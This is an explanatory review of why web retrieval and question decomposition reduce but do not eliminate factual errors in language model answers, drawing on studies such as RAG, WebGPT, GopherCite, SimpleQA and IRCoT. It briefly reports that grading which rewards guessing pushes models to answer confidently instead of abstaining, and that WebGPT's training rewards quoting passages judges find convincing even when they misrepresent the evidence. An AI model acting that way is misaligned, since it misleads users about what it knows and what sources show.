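# Why retrieval and decomposition do not remove factual error from AI answers to complex questions

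## What counts as a factual error in a long or multi-step answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people ask them questions that need several facts to settle or several pages to answer. The answers read smoothly and are often right, but they also contain false statements, worded as confidently as the true ones. These still appear when the system can search the web, split the question into parts and show its reasoning. They are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported. Researchers disagree on the definition, with some counting false statements and others counting unsupported ones.

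### How a model arrives at an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, without looking anything up. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Pretraining adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a vast collection of writing, and developers adjust the model further in post-training.

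A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three tries produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model should have abstained, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". As the paper points out, a model that always abstained would never make an error, so an error rate means little unless we also know how much the model answered.

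This describes closed-book answering, where the model has only the information stored in its parameters during training. With retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a private collection and adds their text to the model's input. The loop stays the same, but the predictions now also depend on that text. The documents make some continuations more probable and others less, but they do not guarantee that the model will follow them.

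A model can be good at one kind of factual task and poor at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models from that year separately on closed-book questions, questions that require a search tool, and long answers that must stay within a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on supplied documents, at 74.2%, and thirteenth on search, at 63.9%, though its search score was within the margin of error of several models ranked near it. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on search, at 74.8%, and second from last on supplied documents, at 36.2%. Because the question sets differ, only the rankings can be compared across tasks.

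### True, supported, consistent

Suppose a user gives a model an old museum leaflet and asks when the museum opens. The leaflet lists nine o'clock, but the museum now opens at ten.

- The model answers "ten", and on other tries "nine" or "half past eight". The answer is true, but the leaflet does not support it and it does not hold steady.
- The model answers "nine", and on other tries "ten" or "eleven". The answer has the leaflet's support, but it is false and unstable.
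- The model answers "eight" on every one of twenty tries. The answer is consistent, contradicts the leaflet and is wrong about the museum.

A statement is truthful if it matches the world, in this case the museum's actual hours. It is grounded if a source supports it, in this case the leaflet. Retrieval affects grounding directly, but it helps truthfulness only to the extent that the documents are accurate.

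Researchers define hallucination differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. It later came to include statements that contradict facts about the world. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering would not, because the reply is true.

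Their remedy is for the evaluator to state explicitly a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it available to the model, and a conflict policy P that determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each checkable claim c in the answer to an input x then gets a value T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown under W and P. The answer counts as a hallucination if any claim is false.

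Under this rule an "unknown" does not count. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) does count it, because it treats a statement as hallucinated if neither the supplied documents nor the knowledge in the model's parameters supports it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares the statement with the training data and the input, not with facts about the world. Its example is a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked for the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. That answer was false by the end of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model answers from memory that they took place in Paris, *HalluLens* counts the true answer as a hallucination. A fall in "hallucinations" can therefore mean different things under different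 definitions, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats the choice of definition as part of what a benchmark measures.

Consistency is an attractive test because it requires only asking the model the same question again, without consulting an outside source. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found a model that sometimes gave the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as G12D. They use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and detect them by sampling several answers and comparing their meanings. They warn that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

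Such stable errors are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen further samples for every wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. They tested nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Unstable errors fell markedly with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As a result, a greater share of the larger models' errors could not be exposed by asking again.

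### The ways a complex answer goes wrong

Some failures need a question with several parts. A multi-hop question calls for several facts found in sequence, each step using the result of an earlier one. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, use the example of a request for the birth date of the lead actor in the film directed by the writer of "Dune". The system has to find the writer, then the film, then the actor, then the date. Between the question and the finished answer, at least eight things can go wrong:

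- A fact is missing. The training text never contained it, or contained it too rarely, and the model fills the gap. In an illustration by Bang and colleagues, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections.
- The model learned a falsehood. Training text includes mistakes and fiction, and, as the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) notes, training has no explicit mechanism for telling them from truths.
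- A fact is out of date, as with the Tokyo Olympics.
- The model misreads a source. Fan and colleagues show a model that cites the question set SimpleQA, a real work, and credits it with time-sensitive questions. SimpleQA in fact requires answers that do not change over time.
- The plan is wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. A system that must find which of two firms grew faster, and looks up only this year's sales, can execute every step perfectly and still fail.
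- The model miscalculates. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn, without writing out any reasoning. Most got the first step right almost every time. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within fifteen turns.
- The question is ambiguous. Frank Herbert wrote the novel "Dune", and David Lynch wrote the screenplay of the 1984 film. Wan and colleagues' worked solution takes Herbert; a reader with the screenplay in mind would take Lynch and end up with another actor.
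- The answer leaves out something that changes its meaning.

Incompleteness is easy to overlook because every sentence in an incomplete answer may be true. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge answers about their own papers. One question was about the tests run on a microphone array before it was deployed. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it omitted the primary test, and most of the lessons for improving the array had come from that kind of testing. The team identified 20 error patterns from 68 question-answer pairs, including incompleteness and invented citations.

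Fan and colleagues would not count several items on this list as "hallucination". They treat the retrieval of irrelevant documents, outdated training data and faulty reasoning as separate failures, because each depends on a different ability. The distinction matters little to someone who has received a wrong answer, but the choice of remedy depends on it. Retrieved documents can supply a missing fact or correct a false or outdated one. They do little to fix a bad plan or clarify an ambiguous question, and they add a new source of error because the model can misread them.

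### Why length and steps matter

To count the errors in a long answer, researchers split it into atomic claims, which are single statements that a checker can judge separately. This process, called claim extraction, requires care. For example, Liu and colleagues insist that "X is likely true" must not become "X is true". An omission produces no atomic claim, so this method does not count it.

If an answer contains n statements, each independently correct with probability p, the probability that all of them are correct is pⁿ. Four steps that are each 95% likely to be correct have a 0.95⁴ = 81% chance of all being correct. For thirty claims at 98% each, the chance is 0.98³⁰ = 55%, so nearly half of such reports contain at least one false statement, even though the average is only 0.6 false statements per report.

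| Accuracy of each statement | All right, 4 statements | All right, 10 | All right, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The same number means different things for a chain of reasoning steps and a list of claims. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the formula for reasoning chains by assuming that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. One wrong step in the "Dune" chain will usually make the date wrong. In a report of thirty claims, a false one leaves the other twenty-nine correct, and the harm depends on which claim is false.

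Sinha and colleagues use the formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to one half. The number is about ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy on each step, which gives roughly 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%. An improvement that looks trivial on single questions therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate.

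Developers' own figures show how much error rates for individual claims and whole answers can differ. In ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, OpenAI found that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the later GPT-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The response figures leave out minor errors, so they cannot be used to test the formula. If errors were independent, at about nine claims per response, roughly seven in ten of o3's answers would contain an error of some size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged mistakes, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Removing one of two falsehoods from an answer lowers the error rate for claims but not for responses.

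The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but models' errors are not. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a model misinterprets a constraint early on and everything that depends on the constraint is wrong too. The paper concludes that the true chance of a flawless answer can fall below pⁿ when errors cluster. If p is the average accuracy over many answers, however, clustering raises that chance above pⁿ. With p at 98%, if the thirty claims in a report were always either all right or all wrong, 98% of reports would be flawless instead of 55%, and every claim in the other 2% would be wrong.

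A chain does worse than the formula predicts when accuracy declines along the way. Wan and colleagues give the exact version, which does not assume that steps are independent. It multiplies together the probability that each step is right given that all earlier steps were right, and those probabilities can fall as the chain continues. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier outputs with correct ones, its accuracy at the hundredth turn was still lower than at the start. Planted mistakes lowered it further, except in "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites contrary evidence that error rates drop at certain points in a sequence. The table is best read as a guide to the size of the problem.

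Researchers explain these errors in four main ways. The first is that models lack the facts, because the training text never contained them, contained them too rarely or has gone out of date. The second, which Wan and colleagues put in mathematical form, is that a complex question requires more at once than a model can reliably handle in a single pass. The third, from Kalai and colleagues, is that most tests reward guessing. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. The fourth is that models cannot detect their own errors, so they answer questions beyond their knowledge as confidently as those within it.

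## The case for giving the model sources

If a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should correct the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) made the classic case for this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They treat a model's parameters as a memory that is fixed after training. Its owners cannot easily extend or correct it, and nobody can see where an answer came from. If the model instead draws on a collection of documents, an editor can change a page in minutes, and anyone who doubts an answer can read the page behind it.

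"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested whether changing a system's documents would update its answers. The test used two copies of Wikipedia, from December 2016 and December 2018, and 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. The same system answered questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each copy. It named the 2016 leader 70% of the time with the 2016 copy, and the 2018 leader 68% of the time with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or lower. Changing the documents had updated the system without any retraining, but about three answers in ten were wrong even with a copy from the right year.

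### From question to cited answer

Lewis and colleagues called their method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Systems differ in detail, but most go through the same steps:

1. The software turns the user's question into a query. Some systems pass on the user's words unchanged. The 2020 system converted the question into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A search program compares the query with an index of documents. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and gave each its own vector.
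3. The program ranks the passages by how well they match the query and keeps the best few, often five or ten. If the passage with the answer misses the cut, the model never sees it.
4. The software adds the text of these passages to the question to form the model's input.
5. The model writes an answer, token by token.
6. The system attaches citations, which can be links, page titles or quotations. The 2020 system gave bare answers, and later ones added this step.

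A model without retrieval has to write its citations from memory. HumanProgress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* describes a test of literature reviews in which GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access.

Lewis and colleagues wrote the method as a formula. The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ pη(z | x) · pθ(y | x, z)

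The factor pη(z | x) is the weight that the search component gives to passage z for this question. It is proportional to exp(d · q), where d is the passage's vector and q is the question's. The product d · q is large when the two match well, and the exponential turns a modest difference in d · q into a large difference in weight. The factor pθ(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes y when given the question and that one passage. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in the answer given the tokens before it. The letters η and θ stand for the parameters of the search component and the answering model. The formula is approximate because it sums over only the top few of the 21 million passages.

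Suppose a search for the opening time of the museum in the previous section returns three passages with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model would answer "ten" with probability 0.9 from the first, 0.2 from the second and 0.5 from the third. The probability of "ten" is then 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.65. Neither the weights nor the model's probabilities measure whether a passage is true. If the out-of-date leaflet matches the question best, it gets the most weight, and "nine" becomes the likely answer.

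Even with sources, the model still uses its memory. Lewis and colleagues built a second version that recomputes the sum over passages at every token, so that different words can draw on different passages. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the passages' weights evened out, and the team found that the model could finish the titles without any passage. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. A correct answer shown beside a source may therefore not have come from that source.

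Retrieval substantially improved factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, RAG matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters. The model that wrote RAG's answers had 400 million. Human evaluators also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written with retrieval and one without. They judged the clue with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and the one without more factual in 7.1%.

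### Models that run their own searches

Basic RAG searches once, before the model starts writing. This is poorly suited to a multi-hop question like the "Dune" example, because the query about the actor depends on which film it is. A search agent chooses its own queries, reads the results, and keeps searching until it decides it has enough information.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early search agent that OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3. At each step, the software showed the model a written summary of the question, the current web page and its progress so far. The model replied with a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. This repeated until the model ended the search, reached 100 actions or had collected the maximum amount of quoted text. It then wrote an answer with the question and its quotations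 as input.

GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the team recorded about 6,000 sessions of people using the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. In its best configuration, WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score.

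Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. These figures don't measure error rates, because the judges weighed coherence and usefulness along with accuracy, and the team found that the judges had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. The remaining false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

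The references were partly meant to help the judges. It is much easier to decide whether a quoted passage supports a technical claim than whether the claim is true, which can take an expert, and judges agree more often about support. Nakano and colleagues warned that judging answers this way also rewards a model for choosing passages that judges will find convincing, even if the passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

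DeepMind's GopherCite used Google to find pages, and the work focused on reading them. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 280 billion parameters to write a claim, the title of a page, and a quotation from that page. The software restricted the quotation to word-for-word text from the retrieved documents, so the model could not invent one. The training resembled WebGPT's, except that the first examples were the model's own answers that raters had judged good.

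The raters called an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answers met both standards for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation, though the samples were small, at 115 and 121 questions respectively. Reference answers written by people met both standards for 83.5% of the short questions. When the team let the system reply "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where the reward model scored its answer lowest, GopherCite's figures for the remaining questions rose to about 90% and 80%.

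A real quotation can still mislead. GopherCite wrote its claim first and then a quotation to go with it, and Menick and colleagues do not say that the quotation is the reason the model made the claim. The reward model received only the chosen quotation, so it could not detect missing context from the rest of the page.

The team found a bigger problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false but popular answers. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. The underlying model, without any sources, scored 21.2% on the latter measure. GopherCite gave fewer true answers than that model (22.4% against 31.0%), but more of its answers were informative (96.9% against 82.2%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain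 controversial books, it answered that they burn them and cited a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Menick and colleagues trace part of the problem to the task of supporting answers with quotations. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer. Some other true statements are hard to support with a short quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to go through every president's occupations.

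WebGPT did better than GopherCite on the same question set, TruthfulQA. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, an improvement on GPT-3. The gap between WebGPT and GopherCite is hard to interpret because they had different underlying models and raters. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. Even so, WebGPT answered one question by claiming that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

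Search agents have since become ordinary products. OpenAI's developer guide shows web search as a built-in tool, with GPT-6 Astra as the example model. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, writes that "don't use chatbots as search engines" was good advice for years and no longer is. That is one experienced user's impression, but measurements on short factual questions support it.

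### The evidence from short questions

The best-known test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer, which two people had to reach independently, using sources that together included at least two different websites. The team checked 1,000 questions further and estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty, for instance because a question is ambiguous or reputable sources disagree. A perfect system would therefore score about 97%.

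Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini without search. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) gives the scores of the versions with search. For GPT-5-thinking, the score without search comes from a Wizwand leaderboard, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. The score with search comes from Fan and colleagues, who cite no source for it.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
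|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 95.1% |

In each row, search removes more than four-fifths of the failures. It also matters more than model size. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4o mini, scored 63% without search, according to *OpenAI pushes AI agent capabilities with new developer API* (2025). The rows do not isolate the effect of search, because OpenAI trained the GPT-4o search versions specifically for this task and the figures come from different test runs. Wizwand, for example, lists GPT-4o at 44% without search, but discrepancies of that size are too small to explain a gap of 40 points or more.

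The gap partly reflects how the team chose SimpleQA's questions. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. They also had to link to a web page that supported the right answer. SimpleQA therefore consists of questions that are hard for models to answer from memory and that the web is known to answer. Search helps less on everyday questions, because a model can answer many of them without it.

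Models can fail to recall facts that were in their training data, which is another reason to give them sources. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions selected for SimpleQA, so the models had probably been trained on most of these facts and still could not reproduce them. Cheng and colleagues use the same reasoning in their closed-book test. They require Wikipedia to support every answer, so that a wrong answer is more likely to show a failure of recall than a fact missing from the training data. More recent models have the same problem. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified* by removing wrong labels and repeated questions from SimpleQA and rebalancing its topics, which left 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best closed-book result, 55.6 on a scale that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted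 questions answered correctly.

### From one fact to a long answer

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions alone and as part of a longer request. The two answers often disagreed. A model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it and then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the request a question came, and correct answers tended to follow one another, as did incorrect ones. A good score on isolated questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will state the same facts correctly in an essay.

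Long answers are also harder to draw from sources. A SimpleQA answer is a name, a date or a number, which the model can often copy from a page. An explanation may need several pages, none of which states the conclusion, so the model has to paraphrase and combine them. WebGPT tended to make mistakes when doing this. GopherCite's drop from 80% on short questions to 67% on explanations is consistent with this difficulty, although the two sets of questions differed in more than length.

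SimpleQA is also too imprecise to show how accurate long answers will be. If a perfect system would score about 97%, a score of 95.1% suggests a true accuracy of about 98%. At that rate, the thirty-claim report from the previous section has a 55% chance of containing no error, compared with 97% at an accuracy of 99.9%. Yet SimpleQA scores for these two accuracy rates would differ by only about two points, less than the share of faulty questions.

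Measured error rates in long answers depend heavily on the subject. HumanProgress reports that when GPT-5 could browse, 0.8% of its claims about people or places were false on LongFact, a test of long answers. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has an error rate of around 1% on LongFact even without browsing, because the topics are so well documented. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that, on typical ChatGPT requests with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. This compares two models, so it does not show how much of the accuracy came from search. On Fan and colleagues' own questions, which call for detailed, cited answers, often on niche subjects, search roughly halved the best system's hallucination rate, but it was still about 30%.

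## The case for smaller steps and visible reasoning

Unlike retrieval, which changes what a model reads before it answers, decomposition changes how the model works through the question. Its supporters argue that a hard question can be split into easy ones, which models answer more reliably, and that written steps let a person or another model find the mistake. In the "Dune" example, a reader who gets only a date has nothing else to check. If the model also names the film and the actor, a reader who knows the film can tell immediately whether the actor is wrong.

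### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that nobody needs to see the whole problem. The idea is older than the models that now use it. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can look up facts and do calculations, but you can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy can also delegate 100 tasks, the next level has up to 10,000 workers.

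Ought expected the method to have trouble with tasks that require people to build up concepts over a long time. For example, someone who attempts an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook has usually worked through the earlier chapters, but a worker with 15 minutes can't do that.

Small tasks appealed to Ought because people can judge them one at a time. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts judging a system by its results with judging it by its method. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. The essay applies this reasoning to a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system searches for studies and checks whether each one addresses the question, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and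 has an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. A layperson may be unable to judge the summary, but can often check whether a study was randomized.

According to Ought, judging a system by its method works even when the right answer won't be known for decades, and it leaves no final score for the system to game. Ought also concedes the main objection, that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already replaced more structured ones.

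Language models made it possible to try the idea without thousands of human workers. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* describes early experiments in which decomposition, or splitting a task into parts, let GPT-3 do arithmetic it otherwise could not. Ought's tutorial of the same name explains that the organization came to see factored cognition as a way to make a model's reasoning explicit and so easier for people to supervise.

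### Writing out the steps

The simplest method keeps the reasoning and the answer in one reply. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Each example showed the reasoning, which they called a chain of thought, before the answer. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers. When they also contained reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

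An intermediate result the model writes down becomes input for the next step. Two variations of the experiment suggest that this matters. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no written reasoning. In the other, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the model did about as well in both variations as when it gave only the answer.

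Writing out reasoning before the answer more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters. It made little difference on one-step problems and sometimes lowered the score. Among the models of 2022, only those with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

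### The compositionality gap

A model can know every fact that a question requires and still answer the question wrongly. Ofir Press and colleagues gave this problem its name in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. To measure the gap, researchers ask a model each part of a question separately and then ask the combined question. They keep only the cases in which the model got every part right:

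compositionality gap = (all parts right, combined answer wrong) / (all parts right)

If a model gets both parts right on 50 questions but the combined answer wrong on 20 of them, the gap is 40%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured this gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. The first two rows of the table compare the smallest and largest models in a family. The other two compare an ordinary model with a "thinking" model of the same generation, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

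| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap is smaller in larger models, but each increase in size narrows it less. The gap fits Wan and colleagues' account of the limits of a single pass. The last two rows suggest that written reasoning helps, though OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to show why it did so much better than GPT-4o.

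Mistakes in grading can make the gap look larger than it is. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a composition gap in mathematics for 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program could not read. Other cases are real failures. On one problem, the small model Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still failed the full problem all eight times. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it from the same material in six of eight attempts.

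The gap is the best argument for decomposition because it shows that models fail some questions even when they can answer every part. By definition, it excludes questions with a part the model gets wrong. Splitting those questions will not help unless the smaller question makes the needed fact easier to recall or look up.

### How a system splits a question

A chain of thought need not contain any explicit questions. Later methods have the model write them out. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, use the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", which is about a roller coaster. The procedure goes like this:

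1. The model writes a sub-question: "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" Some systems write all the sub-questions at the start, while others wait for each answer before they write the next one.
2. The same model, another model or a search program answers it: "Mack Rides".
3. The system inserts this answer into the next sub-question, which becomes "The company Mack Rides is from which country?" The answer is "Germany". Until an earlier answer is available, a placeholder such as "#1" can stand in for it.
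4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has answered every sub-question.
5. The model combines the results into an answer to the original question. Here it only has to repeat "Germany", but for a question about which of two firms grew faster it would have to compare two numbers.

Several well-known methods follow this pattern. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which the model first lists simpler problems and then solves them in order, with the original problem last. Press and colleagues introduced self-ask, in which the model writes sub-questions, which Google Search can answer. In decomposed prompting, one model plans the work and a separate "handler" does each type of sub-task. A handler can be a model with its own worked examples, a search program or a calculator. Khot, Trivedi and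 colleagues compare the handlers to a software library, because a developer can test and replace one without changing the others.

These systems take two common forms, which *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares directly. In the first, the model receives all the sub-questions and answers them in a single call, meaning one run from prompt to finished reply. In the second, the software makes a separate call for each sub-question. In the paper's version of this second form, each call contains only the current sub-question, with the earlier answers filled in, and leaves out the original question and the rest of the plan.

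A single call is cheaper and lets the model use everything it has written so far, while separate calls keep irrelevant material out of each step. Anthropic's *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* (2023) considers both forms and points out that details in the original question such as someone's age or ethnicity, which could bias the whole of a single reply, cannot affect a sub-question that the model answers separately.

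Separate calls can also remove information the model needs. One question in the study by Madhwal and colleagues is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The steps are to list the founding members, find their capitals and choose the northernmost. If the first answer omits Germany, the model will choose Amsterdam instead of Berlin in the last call, and nothing in that call's input shows that a capital is missing. Least-to-most prompting is a compromise, since it can use a separate call for each problem but includes the earlier problems and solutions in each call.

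Khot, Trivedi and colleagues found that splitting a procedure into separate prompts gave more accurate results than spelling out the same procedure in a single chain of thought. The task was to take the letter at a given position from each word in a list and join the letters. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy as the lists grew from three words to five, while the accuracy of the single chain of thought fell.

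### Searching between the steps

The Lost Gravity question needs more than one search, as with the film and the actor in the "Dune" example. The roller coaster's Wikipedia page does not mention where Mack Rides built it, and nothing in the question points to the page on Mack Rides.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced IRCoT, a system that alternates between reasoning and searching. It first retrieves a few paragraphs that match the question. The model reads them and writes one sentence of reasoning. The software uses that sentence as the next search query and adds the new paragraphs to the collection, which can hold up to 15. The model then reads the larger collection and writes another sentence, and the cycle repeats until it states an answer or has written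 eight sentences. Finally, the model answers the question afresh from the collected paragraphs.

The team tested IRCoT with GPT-3 on 500 questions from each of four sets of multi-hop questions. IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the paragraphs that the question writers had marked as necessary than a single search did. Answer scores, which measure how closely the words match the reference answer, rose by 7 to 13 points on three of the sets. They did not rise on the fourth, even though the search results were much better. The team suspects that GPT-3 had already learned most of the facts for that set, because it did about as well there without any documents. A model with 3 billion parameters also did better with IRCoT than GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, did with a single search.

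Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues also checked the answers to 40 questions from each set by hand and counted how many chains of reasoning contained a false statement. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved that number on one set and cut it by 40% on another. One question asked which 1935 musical featured the tap-dancing soloist from *My Feet Keep Dancing*. Without documents, GPT-3 named Eleanor Powell as the soloist, and the rest of its reasoning was about the wrong person. With IRCoT, it correctly named Fayard Nicholas and then found the film.

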